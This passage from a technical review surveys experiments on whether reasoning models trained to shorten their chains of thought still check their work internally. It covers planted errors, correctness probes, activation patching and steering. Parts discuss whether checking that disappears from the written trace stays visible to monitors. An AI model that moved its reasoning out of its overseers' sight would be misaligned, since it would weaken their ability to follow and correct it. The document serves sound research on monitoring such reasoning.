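| MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge questions) | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

On GSM8K the model recovered from 96% of the alterations and hardly ever mentioned one. This is weak evidence that it checks its work without writing the checks down, because the problems are easy enough for it to reach the answer without the altered step. On a harder arithmetic task from BIG-Bench Hard, changed numbers led to a wrong answer in 64.5% of continuations.

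Jia and Mu attribute almost all of this variation to task difficulty, but the kind of alteration also seems to matter. When they inserted misleading sentences instead of changing numbers, the arithmetic and counting tasks in BIG-Bench Hard had error rates of only 19% to 24%. A comparison between two models therefore has to use the same kinds of alteration on both.

Bypass is also hard to distinguish from self-correction. Jia and Mu had a language model classify the continuations that did not end in a wrong answer, using four wordings of the instructions. The share labelled as bypass ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%. Two people who labelled 500 continuations agreed on 97.4% of them, and always agreed on whether the error had propagated. The final answer is therefore a dependable measurement, but separating written from unwritten recovery requires human labels.

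Phan and colleagues tried to rule out this explanation for their results. In one version they hid the question, so that the model had only the corrupted trace, and in another they made the answer begin with "Based on my thinking above". The model still gave right answers after wrong traces in both versions. It also did so on new problems that could not have been in the training data, so memorisation is an unlikely explanation.

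Hiding the question stops the model from solving the problem from scratch. But if the trace contains 3 + 4 = 6, the model can still add the 3 and the 4 without registering the 6. The prescribed opening phrase changes how the answer begins but may not change which numbers the model uses. The experiments make it unlikely that the model ignored the trace entirely, but it could still have skipped the wrong number.

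### An alteration that nothing contradicts

The investigator can measure how often a model ignores a step by altering it in a way that nothing in the problem contradicts. This isn't possible in an ordinary problem, because the question fixes the value of every step. It takes a question that leaves something for the model to choose, in two versions:

> A farm has 20 animals, all goats or hens, with at least five of each. Choose how many of each, and work out the number of legs.

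> A farm has at least five goats and at least five hens. Choose how many of each there are, and work out the number of legs.

Suppose the trace for both begins "Let there be 8 goats and 12 hens", which gives 56 legs. The investigator changes the 12 to 11. The altered sentence is the same in both versions, but only the first question contradicts it, because 8 and 11 make 19, not 20.

| What the model does with the altered sentence | Answer when the question states 20 animals | Answer when it states no total |
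|---|---|---|
| Ignores it and chooses its own numbers | Usually not 54 | Usually not 54 |
| Follows it without checking | 54 | 54 |
| Uses it and checks it | 56, or another total that fits 20 animals | 54 |

A model that follows the alteration when nothing contradicts it, but resists it when something does, is checking. If *n* is the share of continuations that follow the uncontradicted alteration and *d* the share that follow the detectable error, the share of used steps that the model successfully checks is roughly

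(*n* − *d*) / *n*.

Two hypothetical models show why the comparison is necessary. Both follow the detectable error 30% of the time, so they appear to recover from 70% of errors. The first follows the uncontradicted alteration 90% of the time, so the formula gives 67%. The second follows it only 40% of the time, so the formula gives 25%, because most of its apparent recoveries come from not using the step.

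A model might still calculate the number of hens as 20 − 8 whenever the question allows it, and take the number from the trace only when it has no other source. Its answers would look like those of a model that compares the calculated number with the one in the trace and finds a mismatch. Telling the two models apart probably requires looking at their hidden states. For many practical purposes the difference is small, since both avoid the error, but only the model that compares the numbers has a check that could also trigger a warning.

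### Lost ability or unused ability

If the shortened model fails to recover, it may have lost the ability to recognise the error, or it may have the ability and not use it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates the two by putting the same error either in the model's own unfinished response or in the user's message. A model that corrects the error in the user's message but not in its own response can evidently recognise it.

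Tsui calls the gap a blind spot and measures it as

1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's response) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message).

If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the user makes the mistake and 28% of the time when the mistake is in its own response, its blind spot is 65%. The average blind spot across 14 non-reasoning models was 64.5%. The errors ranged from simple ones, such as 1 + 1 = 3, to real mistakes in long solutions.

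Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, without training. Fine-tuning on 5,306 examples of error correction reduced it by 76.0%. Tsui traces the problem to training data. The typical example contained no correction markers in the ordinary fine-tuning datasets examined, but 170 in one dataset of reasoning traces.

The same comparison would be useful for a shortened model. If the model corrects an error in the user's message as often as the starting model does, but leaves the same error uncorrected in its own trace, then training has stopped the checking without removing the ability to correct errors. If adding "Wait" restores recovery, that supports the same conclusion. It isn't evidence that the model had been checking silently, though, because the added word prompts a written check.

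None of these experiments compares a model before and after training with a length penalty. The closest result comes from the researchers who applied Arora and Zanette's reward to Qwen3-4B. They gave the model a text of about 2,500 tokens containing one misspelled word, "independant", and asked how many spelling errors there were. The task still tests whether the model checks for errors, although the error was in the text and not in the model's own reasoning.

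The starting model went through the text word by word and was right 94% of the time. After 100 steps of training at α = 0.4, its accuracy fell to 84%. In half of the wrong cases, it had gone through the text a paragraph at a time and reported no errors. When the researchers told it to work step by step, it went back to checking each word, so it had not lost the ability.

This experiment is small, with each figure coming from about 100 attempts at a single text, and the 95% interval for the 10-point drop runs from about 1 to 19 points. It also compares the trained model with the starting model, not with a control model, so the rest of the training could have caused the drop. Still, it is an example of checking that became less thorough without moving inside, and a monitor could see the model skimming in the trace.

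### Planted errors and the model's own

A planted error is usually a slip in a step that the model can do correctly. The model's own errors tend to occur where it is confused, and the same confusion may prevent it from noticing them. A model could therefore do well on planted errors and still miss most of its own.

Phan and colleagues found a large difference of this kind. On unaltered GSM8K problems, the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model reached a wrong conclusion in its trace and then gave the right answer only 1.9% of the time, and the other models did so less than 1% of the time. These percentages exaggerate the contrast because they are shares of all problems, and the traces were seldom wrong. The 8-billion-parameter model reached a wrong conclusion in 17.5% of its traces, so it recovered from about 11% of its errors. On GSM8K, the other three models recovered from between 5% and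 9% of theirs. These rates are still far below the 55% to 78% that the DeepSeek-R1 models achieved with planted errors.

The results of Wu and colleagues suggest that making planted errors realistic is not enough. They modelled their planted multiplication errors on mistakes that models make, such as forgetting to carry a digit. Their error generator could exactly reproduce at least 95% of the 100 natural errors they collected from each model. They then compared how the trained models handled planted errors and natural errors from a twin model trained only on correct solutions.

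| Model and task | Planted errors recognised | Natural errors recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |

Recognising an error did not guarantee a correction either. On multiplication, Qwen2.5 corrected 99% of planted errors but only 40% of natural ones. In a quarter of its failures to correct natural errors, it repeated the original mistake. Wu and colleagues conclude that natural errors are hard because of their context, meaning that the reasons a model makes a particular mistake at a particular point still apply when it looks again.

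Tsui took errors that models had left uncorrected in their own work, moved those errors into the user's message, and tested whether the same models would catch them. The models caught between 4.3% and 10.8%. So a model can catch some of the errors it leaves in its own work, but not most of them, at least with this method.

The investigator should therefore repeat the main test with natural errors. This means sampling many traces from both models, finding the first wrong step in each, cutting the trace just after it and letting both models continue. To make the clean copy, the investigator corrects the wrong step. The sample should include traces in which the model later corrected itself, because traces that ended in a wrong answer leave out the errors that the model is best at catching.

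Each model needs to continue from both its own errors and the other model's. The shortened model may make fewer mistakes than the starting model, and those that remain may be harder to notice. If each model were tested only on its own errors, the shortened model could have a lower recovery rate even if it checks just as well.

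## Look for a correctness signal in hidden states

When a model recovers from a planted error without writing a check, its answer often doesn't show whether it detected the error or never used the wrong step. Its hidden states might show which happened. If the model tests answers internally, those states should differ between answers that pass the test and answers that fail it. An investigator can look for this difference by training a probe, a small classifier, to predict from the hidden states whether an answer is right.

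A probe can predict well whether the model's answer is correct even if the model checks nothing, for example by detecting easy problems. Most of the work is therefore in controlling for such alternative explanations.

### Training and scoring a probe

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, provide a recipe to start from. They divided each trace into chunks that each contained an intermediate answer, and recorded the last layer's hidden state at the chunk's final token. A language model marked each answer right or wrong against the known solution. The probe then learned to turn the hidden state *h* into a probability that the answer is right. In its simplest form, the probe is

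*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*),

where training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*, and σ is the same sigmoid function as in Arora and Zanette's reward. Some of the probes had an extra layer of 16 or 32 units, but the linear form was often enough. Small probes are safer, because a large one might work out for itself whether the answer is right.

Zhang and colleagues began a new chunk at words such as "wait", "double-check" and "verify", but a shortened model may no longer write these words. It is better to locate the candidate answers directly, as Kang and colleagues did, and read the hidden state just after each one. In the goat problem, that means reading at "g = 8", before "Wait, let me check". A probe that reads after "32 + 24 = 56. Good" could be picking up the written check. *ChainSearch* (2026) points out that a trace with backtracking has many token positions to read, so the investigator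 should choose the position and layer without looking at the test problems.

Token limits can make correctness labels wrong, which matters for models with different trace lengths. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, found that 60.6% of a model's GSM8K answers counted as correct under a limit of 224 tokens. With 448 tokens, 94.2% of its readable answers were correct. Many of the answers marked wrong had hit the limit before finishing, and a probe trained on such labels learns to predict length.

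All the answers to one problem must go into either the training set or the test set. Otherwise the probe can match a test answer to a problem it was trained on and predict correctness from how often the model got that problem right. Kirin reports that splitting answers at random, without grouping them by problem, had inflated results in earlier work on the same model.

Accuracy is a poor measure of a probe when most answers are right. On GSM8K, the probe that Zhang and colleagues trained for QwQ-32B was 83% accurate, but it labelled nearly every answer as right. AUROC is a better measure. It is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

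Calibration is a separate matter. If a probe gives 100 answers a probability of 0.8, about 80 of them should be right. The expected calibration error groups answers with similar scores and averages the mismatch:

*ECE* = Σ (share of answers in the group) × |average score − share right|.

Suppose 60 answers have a score of 0.9 and 51 of them are right, while 40 have a score of 0.4 and 20 are right. The error is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10, or 0.07.

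### Models recheck answers that the probe reads as right

Zhang and colleagues trained probes for QwQ-32B and five distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. They used GSM8K, MATH, AIME and KnowLogic, a set of multiple-choice logic questions. When the training and test problems came from the same dataset, the probes' AUROC was usually above 0.7 and their calibration error ranged from 0.01 to 0.14. The probe for the 32-billion-parameter distilled model had an AUROC above 0.9 on AIME, though that test had only 104 answers from 25 problems.

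Probes carried over to other datasets with mixed success. These are the results for the 8-billion-parameter model, with AUROC first and calibration error second:

| Probe trained on | Tested on GSM8K | Tested on MATH | Tested on AIME | Tested on KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82, 0.05 | 0.80, 0.08 | 0.69, 0.25 | 0.56, 0.10 |
| MATH | 0.83, 0.04 | 0.84, 0.03 | 0.76, 0.28 | 0.63, 0.08 |
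| KnowLogic | 0.77, 0.17 | 0.74, 0.19 | 0.81, 0.31 | 0.67, 0.07 |

The probe trained on KnowLogic ranked AIME answers well, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated, so an investigator who applied a fixed threshold to them might conclude that the signal had disappeared.

The researchers could also predict correctness before the model had stated its answer. On MATH, the probe's accuracy peaked at 79% near the end of a chunk and was 14% lower a tenth of the way through. Early prediction can save tokens, but it makes the probe harder to interpret as evidence of checking, since the model can't have checked an answer it hasn't reached.

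The researchers then stopped the 8-billion-parameter model's reasoning on MATH once the probe scored an intermediate answer above a threshold. Without early stopping, accuracy was 88.6%. A threshold of 0.9 kept accuracy at 88.6% and saved 19% of the tokens, and a threshold of 0.85 saved 24% with accuracy at 88.2%. At 0.8, accuracy was 87.4%, compared with about 82.5% when they always stopped after a fixed number of answers and used a similar number of tokens.

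The model therefore often keeps rechecking answers that the probe already scores as correct. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models encode correctness but don't use that information efficiently. A length penalty might teach a model to use it, which would fit Arora and Zanette's suggestion that the trained model recognises a right answer and stops. An investigator can look for this by reading the probe where the shortened model stops. If the model is using the signal, it should stop more often after high-scoring answers than after low-scoring ones on the same problem. If it has only learned to stop after its first answer, the score should make little difference.

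### Reading the answer before the trace ends

Another kind of probe predicts which answer the model will eventually give, right or wrong. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained such probes on DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion). They used four-option questions from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, and also tested the probes on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions.

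A linear probe that read one token at a time predicted R1's final choice on MMLU with 31.85% accuracy, not far above chance. An attention probe reached 87.98%. It reads all the tokens so far and learns how much weight to give each:

score for option *k* = Σ *aₜ* × (*wₖ* · *hₜ*),

where *hₜ* is the hidden state at token *t* and the weights *aₜ* add up to 1. It can therefore use a token where the model settled on an option, even if later tokens carry little information about that choice. The linear probes in Zhang and colleagues' experiments had an easier task, because they read the hidden state right where the model had given an answer.

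An attention probe is more powerful, so it might be solving the questions itself. Boppana and colleagues trained one on random labels, and it scored 28.24%. This is weak evidence against that possibility, because training on random labels wouldn't help any probe on new questions. Stronger evidence is that probes made accurate predictions from R1's layers 20 to 60 but not from its early layers. A probe that could solve the questions from the words alone should have been accurate on the early layers too.

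The researchers compared the probe with a text monitor, a language model that read the same partial trace and identified which option R1 seemed likely to choose. On MMLU, the probe was accurate from the start of the trace, long before the text monitor was. On GPQA-Diamond, both improved gradually. The researchers measured this contrast as the average difference between the slopes of the two accuracy curves.

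| Model | MMLU | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS | 0.435 | 0.227 |

A small value means only that the curves rise at similar rates, so a probe that stayed 30 points ahead of the monitor throughout would score zero. Some of the MMLU result also comes from the monitor's instructions, which told it not to solve the question and to answer "N/A" until the text showed a preference. A monitor allowed to guess from the question would have started higher.

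On one MMLU history question, the probe gave R1's final choice a probability of over 90% before the reasoning began. R1 then went through the four options three times and the probability did not change, so those passes probably only confirmed the answer. On a question about Python, R1 first favoured the answer correct in Python 2. At step 38 it took into account that the question was about Python 3, and the text and the probe's prediction both changed.

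Boppana and colleagues looked for this pattern in 522 MMLU traces. In 215 of them, the probe's confidence started at 90% or more and never fell below 90%. These traces had 0.020 reconsiderations, realisations and backtracks combined per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. For backtracks alone, the rates were 0.001 in the 215 traces and 0.003 in the others. Most backtracking therefore occurred in traces where the probe was less settled, but the roughly twofold difference across all three behaviours is much weaker than the abstract's claim that they appear "almost exclusively" in such traces.

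The evidence that written reconsiderations coincide step by step with shifts in the probe's confidence is inconsistent. For R1 on MMLU, a reconsideration was twice as likely in the ten steps after a large shift as in other ten-step stretches. This didn't hold on GPQA-Diamond. In GPT-OSS, the reconsideration tended to come before the shift, and different window sizes gave different results. An investigator can't assume that each "wait" marks a change in the hidden states.

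A probe's ability to decode the answer early is also not evidence of an unwritten check, because on a question that mainly requires recall, the model may retrieve the answer without checking it.

### Three things a probe may be reading

A probe that predicts correctness may be reading the answer itself, the model's general confidence or the problem's difficulty, or the result of a check. Each needs a different control.

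Some answers are right more often than others. Small whole numbers are common in school problems, for example, so a probe could learn to favour them. The investigator can rule this out by keeping the answer and changing the question. "There are 8 goats" is right for 20 animals with 56 legs but wrong for 20 animals with 58 legs, where there are 9. A probe that uses only the answer will give both cases the same score.

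The probe may also be detecting whether the model will keep its answer. To test this, the investigator can compare the probe's scores on wrong answers that the model later changes with its scores on wrong answers that the model keeps. If the kept ones score almost as high as right answers, the probe is detecting whether the model will keep an answer rather than whether the answer is right. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) describes a related problem. As a model evaluated solutions with invalid reasoning but a valid final answer, probes trained to detect whether the reasoning was valid came to reflect the validity of the answer.

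**Confidence and difficulty.** A probe can get a high AUROC across problems by giving low scores to every answer on the hard ones. Comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same problem controls for this. Kirin did this with a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its layers several times for each token. The probe had an AUROC of 0.758 on logic questions, using only the first 48 tokens of reasoning, before the model had stated an answer. On a second set of questions, a baseline that used the model's confidence in its tokens and simple features of the question did about as well as the hidden states. But when Kirin compared two answers to the same question, the probe scored the right one higher in 74% of 73 pairs, so its scores reflected more than difficulty.

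*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) used a similar control. Across 18 problems that a 3-billion-parameter model sometimes got right, the probe's average error score was 0.48 for wrong traces and 0.28 for right ones. The one reasoning model tested, a distilled 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, showed no significant difference. Only 14 problems had both right and wrong traces, so the test could have missed a moderate effect.

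Two attempts at the same problem still differ in their text, and the wrong one may simply sound more hesitant. The investigator therefore needs a text-only baseline, a classifier that predicts the same labels from the words alone. The conclusion depends heavily on how strong this baseline is. Yuan and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.79 from hidden states after the first reasoning step and 0.59 from word frequencies. They interpret the difference as error awareness that does not show in the text, but word frequencies capture very little of what a reader would notice. In Kirin's experiment, a fine-tuned language model that read the same 48 tokens did about as well as the probe.

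*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) used a better baseline than word frequencies, built from eleven features of the text, including how often the model verified or backtracked. For Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, this baseline scored 0.78 and 0.77, while the probe scored 0.81 for both, so the probe used a little information that the baseline lacked. Training for brevity would remove some of the features the baseline uses, so the investigator has to retrain it for each model.

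Subhnil and colleagues' results also show that a correctness probe can fail to detect errors. They sampled continuations from points along each wrong trace to find where the model lost its chance of a right answer. Their probe was well calibrated overall, but for the larger model it gave at least a 0.5 probability of correctness to 81% of the wrong traces in which one step had ended that chance. A probe trained to find that step in the smaller model's traces came within two steps of it 46.3% of the time, compared with 46.9% for a rule based only on the trace's length. The step labels came from a small number of continuations, so noise may have hidden a real signal.

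The investigator can look for the result of a check more directly by reusing the two farm questions from the recovery test, where changing 12 hens to 11 contradicts only the question that states a total. If the probe's score falls by 0.30 for that question and 0.05 for the other, the 0.25 difference is a response to the contradiction rather than to the unfamiliar number. The score should also fall only after the 11 appears. Even then, the model may not act on the mismatch it has registered.

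### Comparing the three models

To find out whether training changed the signal, the investigator needs a new probe for each of the starting, control and shortened models, as well as the starting model's probe applied unchanged to the other two. These invented AUROC values show why both are necessary:

| Result for the shortened model | Starting model's probe | Newly trained probe |
|---|---|---|
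| The signal is unchanged | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| The signal has the same strength in a different form | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| A linear probe can no longer read the signal well | 0.60 | 0.60 |

A linear probe measures hidden states along one direction. If training rotates the direction that separates right from wrong answers, the old probe picks up less of the separation, even though the information is still there. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) measured this for probes that detect harmful requests. Distillation or instruction training rotated the relevant direction by 17° to 35°, but the old probe's AUROC on the main test set changed by at most 0.027. In the distilled models, rotation alone would have left 82% to 86% of the separation between the two classes, but the old probe kept 88% to 98%.

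Correctness probes may not be as robust, and longer training can cause more drift. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) describes probes that lost accuracy as training continued but recovered it after realignment. In another experiment in the paper, newly trained probes also lost accuracy, so the information itself was gone.

The new probes need equal amounts of training data. A model with shortened reasoning states fewer intermediate answers, so its probe might do worse because it had fewer examples. The training sets should also have the same share of right answers, and the investigator should compare the models on the same problems.

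Comparing the models is also difficult if each model's probe reads that model's own traces, because the models then differ in both their text and their hidden states. As with planted errors, the safest approach is to run all the models on traces from both the starting model and the shortened model.

A correctness signal in the shortened model is not enough to show that checking moved inside. The models Zhang and colleagues studied had no special training for brevity, and their hidden states predicted correctness even while they wrote long checks. The investigator has to show that something changed, and the most informative place to look is between an answer and the check that used to follow it. The AUROC values below are again invented.

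| Model | Just after the answer | After the written check |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Control model | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Shortened model, if checking moved inside | 0.88 | No check |
| Shortened model, if checking stopped | 0.70 | No check |

In the starting model, writing the check improves the signal from 0.70 to 0.90. If the shortened model reaches 0.88 without a written check, while the control model stays at 0.70, the length penalty has probably led it to do more of the checking internally. If all three models reach 0.88 just after the answer, the signal was already there before training. The shortened model might also need a few more tokens to develop the signal, so the investigator should take readings up to the start of its final answer.

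### What happens to the signal during training

No published study appears to have probed a model for correctness before and after training with a length penalty. Lewis-Lim and colleagues compared three methods of training for brevity on three reasoning models, but they measured faithfulness and monitorability, which concern what a reader can learn from the trace.

The closest experiment is in Bangera and Gupta (2026), *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*. They examined 13 versions of OLMo-2-1B, saved between steps 200 and 2,600 of reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers and had no length penalty. They planted three kinds of arithmetic error in GSM8K solutions and trained probes to detect each error from a later step that depended on it. When the error was an operand changed by 3, the probes' AUROC stayed between 0.798 and 0.840, a range smaller than the uncertainty in the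 individual values. Results for the other two kinds were similarly flat. Meanwhile, the model's accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%.

A probe might be too crude to detect a change, so the researchers also trained probes to distinguish early versions of the model from late ones. These reached an AUROC of 0.93 at the final answer but were close to chance at the intermediate steps. Training had changed the hidden states where the model gives its answer, with no comparable change where it reasons.

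This suggests that ordinary reinforcement learning can improve accuracy without strengthening the internal signal for errors. The result is narrow because the model is small, its solutions are only about 180 tokens long, and the first version had already been trained for 200 steps. The training also had no length penalty, which would have added an incentive to do without written checks.

An unchanged AUROC would not settle whether a shortened model's checking moved inside or stopped, either. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) compared six base models with versions further trained as assistants. Probes classified negated statements as true or false almost perfectly in every model, but several of the base models gave poor answers when asked. The further training corrected those answers, although the information was already in the hidden states. A length penalty could similarly teach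 a model to act on a correctness signal it already had, without changing the probe's score.

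## Test whether the internal signal affects what the model does

A probe can show that hidden states contain information about errors, but the model may not use that information. To find out if it does, the investigator has to change the hidden states and see whether the model behaves differently.

One way is to remove a component, either by switching off part of the network or by replacing its output. If the model then recovers from fewer errors, it was relying on that part. The other way is steering, which adds a direction to the hidden states. The investigator averages the hidden states in two groups of cases, for example after errors and after correct steps, and takes the difference:

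*v* = (mean of *h* in the first group) − (mean of *h* in the second group).

The software then replaces each hidden state *h* with *h* + α × *v* as the model runs, where α sets the strength. If adding *v* makes the model check more, the rest of the network can respond to that signal. But the added vector may be stronger than anything the model produces by itself, so removing the signal is better evidence than steering of what the model normally does.

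### A model that labels every attempt

*The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model* (Lee, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed example of removal. The researchers used the DeepSeek-R1 recipe to train a 3-billion-parameter model on CountDown, a puzzle where the player combines three or four given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. Given 20, 14 and 40 and a target of 28, the model tries one combination after another, writing "(not 28)" after each failure and "(this works)" when it reaches 40 × 14 / 20 = 28. The format became so regular that the researchers knew exactly where each verdict would appear.

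The researchers trained linear probes on 327,680 hidden states from just before the verdict. After the first few layers, the probes usually separated right attempts from wrong ones with over 90% accuracy. But just before the verdict, the model is about to write "this" or "not", so a probe could be detecting the upcoming word. They therefore looked for the parts of the network that produce the verdict.

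They began with the feed-forward blocks, which process each token's hidden state separately and add a weighted sum of stored vectors to it. In each layer, they picked the 50 vectors most similar to the probe's direction for a correct attempt. Some of these vectors corresponded to words such as "exactly" and "correctly". Switching off the selected vectors in layers 18 to 36 lowered the probability of "this" from 0.98 to 0.70 (the paper's figures show a larger drop), but "this" was still the most likely word.

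Switching off the vectors for a wrong attempt as well had a surprisingly stronger effect, because an inactive unit in this model has a slightly negative value instead of zero. An inactive "wrong" vector therefore pushes the model slightly towards "right", and switching it off removes that push.

The researchers then studied attention heads, the parts of each layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. To judge an attempt, the model presumably has to compare it with the target in the prompt. Of the model's 576 heads, 33 gave at least 10% of their attention to the target when an attempt was right. The researchers ranked these 33 by how strongly their weights would activate the "right" feed-forward vectors, then switched them off one after another.

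Switching off just three heads, all in layer 17, was enough to disable verification. The researchers used 300 puzzles where the model had originally accepted its correct solution, and switched the heads off only when a verdict was due. With all 33 heads off, or just those three, the model almost always rejected the solution and kept searching. The activations of most "right" feed-forward vectors also fell to around zero or below, which suggests that the heads normally activate them.

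Lee and colleagues say they have not found a full circuit, the complete set of connected parts that does the checking. They ranked the heads in other ways and got different sets that also disabled verification, although one head in layer 17 appears in every set they list.

They repeated the experiment on two other models, with five worked examples in the prompt so that each would use the same format. In the base model, before any reinforcement learning, switching off the 33 heads again worked nearly every time, counting cases where the model rejected a correct solution and accepted it later. Switching off only the three heads had a weaker effect. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning strengthened an existing mechanism and concentrated it in fewer heads.

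The other model was a 14-billion-parameter distillation of DeepSeek-R1, and its verification was much harder to disable. The smallest set of heads that worked included 351 of the model's 1,920. Even then, the model usually rejected the correct solution at first but soon corrected itself, as in "Wait, 68 - 11 + 5 is 62 so that works."

CountDown is an unusually favourable case because the target is in the prompt and the model always writes its verdict. The experiment therefore shows part of the internal mechanism behind a written check, but not whether the same heads would affect the answer if the model wrote no verdict.

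The test also covered only correct solutions, which the damaged model rejected. A model that had stopped checking would instead accept wrong ones. The three heads are evidently needed to recognise a correct solution, but the experiment doesn't show that they are needed to notice a wrong one.

### An internal check can be shallow

In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) studied how models notice errors. They had four models of 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters judge whether solutions to short addition problems were valid. One solution read "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 13 apples".

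The researchers looked for the parts of the model responsible for detecting errors with activation patching, which takes three runs. The first records a component's activity on a prompt where the model detects the error. The second runs the model on a prompt where it doesn't report one. The third repeats the second run with the recorded activity in place of the component's own. If the verdict changes, the component affects error detection. They used a faster approximation to search the whole network, then patched individual heads directly.

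All four models relied heavily on components called consistency heads, which compare the digits of the calculated result with those of the final answer. These heads can detect a mismatch between 16 and 13, but not an error that gives 16 in both places. The smallest general-purpose model classified about 60% of problem pairs correctly when the two numbers disagreed, but only about 12% when the same wrong number appeared in both places. Patching six consistency heads was enough to change its classifications.

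Every model could calculate 5 + 8 correctly when asked. But the correct sum appeared in the hidden states only in the higher layers, after the middle layers had made the comparison. Copying the hidden state from layer 22 into layer 1 of the same model raised its accuracy on the repeated errors by around 81 points.

A written check avoids this problem because every layer can read the recomputed sum from the text. An unwritten check might catch a miscopied number but miss a miscalculation that the rest of the trace is consistent with, so an investigator should plant both kinds of error.

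### Steering a model towards checking

In some traces, the model writes a correct check and then ignores it. Zhao and colleagues tried to steer models into using such checks. They averaged the hidden states for steps with high True Thinking Scores, did the same for steps with low scores, and used the difference between the two averages as the steering direction.

The first test of the direction used traces where a model had answered correctly despite an altered step. If adding the direction at that step makes the answer wrong, the model has probably started using the altered step. With a distilled 7-billion-parameter model on AMC problems, the answer became wrong in 55% of cases at the most effective layer, compared with 4% for a random vector of the same size. Adding the direction also increased the model's attention to the step.

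Next, they took cases where a model had followed earlier errors to a wrong answer even though its trace contained a correct self-verification. Adding the direction to the verification steps recovered at best about 51% of these cases. A fair part of that recovery may have nothing to do with checking. In a related test, where they subtracted the direction to make models disregard an altered step, random vectors alone corrected between 21% and 77% of wrong answers, depending on the model and the problems. Zhao and colleagues describe their result as an existence proof, which seems right, since it shows that a model can have a correct check in its trace and the ability to use it, and still not use it.

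Phan and colleagues built a "critique vector" by taking a model's average hidden states when it answered correctly despite a planted error in its trace, and subtracting the average for ordinary correct answers. Adding the vector raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on GSM8K problems with planted errors from 77% to nearly 90%, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to just above 50%.

On ordinary GSM8K problems, subtracting the vector lowered the same model's accuracy by only about 7 points, from 57.7% to 50.8%. The loss was larger after errors, as one would expect if the vector controlled checking. But the paper elsewhere reports 95.8% accuracy for this model on ordinary GSM8K problems, so the 57.7% baseline is hard to trust.

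The models may also have corrected the errors in writing, as they do in the final answers of four of the paper's examples. The words most closely associated with the vector include "Wait" and "Nope", so adding the vector may only make the model more likely to object in writing.

Steering can also make a model stop checking. In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) asked three 32-billion-parameter models to rate their confidence each time they stated an answer. They then computed a confidence direction by subtracting low-confidence hidden states from high-confidence ones. Subtracting this direction right after an answer raised the probability that the next word was "wait", "but" or similar by 36 to 42 percentage points, and adding it lowered that probability by 22 to 34 points. When they kept adding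 the direction after an answer partway through the trace, the models wrote about 1,300 fewer tokens and stated an answer about four fewer times, with little loss of accuracy.

A length penalty could have a similar effect by making a model more confident in all its answers, right or wrong. Its written checks would then disappear even though no checking had moved inside. An investigator can test this by measuring how far the shortened model's hidden states lie along the confidence direction after both wrong and right answers. Cheng and colleagues warn that their results don't guarantee that models naturally use the direction as much as steering does. In one of their three models, the strength of the signal was not correlated with whether the model settled on an answer.

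Other researchers have found directions for related behaviour. *Unveiling the Latent Directions of Reflection in Large Language Models* (2025) describes vectors that strengthen or inhibit reflection on planted errors, though the model did not write the reasoning that contains them. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) reports that a direction from a base model triggers backtracking in the version trained to reason, but does not fully explain the behaviour. This gives some hope that an investigator could find a component before training for brevity and still recognise it afterwards.

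### A readable signal that steering could not exploit

Yuan and colleagues argue that the error signal they found in hidden states is "diagnostic, not causal". Removing the error direction during generation raised accuracy by at most 4 points, and at the highest strength it lowered a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 6 points. They also blended hidden states from correct traces into incorrect ones. With an equal blend, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 65% to zero because its output became incoherent.

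These failures show that the signal is hard to use for improving answers, but they are weaker evidence that the model ignores it. If the direction signals that an error has occurred, removing it would remove the warning and leave the error in place, so there is no reason to expect better answers. The blending experiment broke the model's general ability to write, which could hide any effect on checking. A more useful test would remove the signal in cases where the model normally recovers from its errors and check whether it still does.

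Recovering from a mistake without writing any text is at least possible in models designed to reason in hidden states. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that one such model settled on an answer and later switched to another in 32% of cases, and was 34% more accurate in those cases. However, only about half of the switches were to the correct answer, and a switch may not have come from a check.

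Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, studied models that reason in hidden steps and removed one of the six steps by setting it to zero. In several of the models, this changed 10% to 20% or more of the answers on GSM8K. This measures how much the answer depends on a step, but not whether the step does any checking. A model whose visible reasoning has been shortened also has no designated hidden steps, so the investigator first has to find the component to remove.

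### A test for the shortened model

The decisive test combines removal with planted errors. Nobody appears to have run it on a model trained for brevity.

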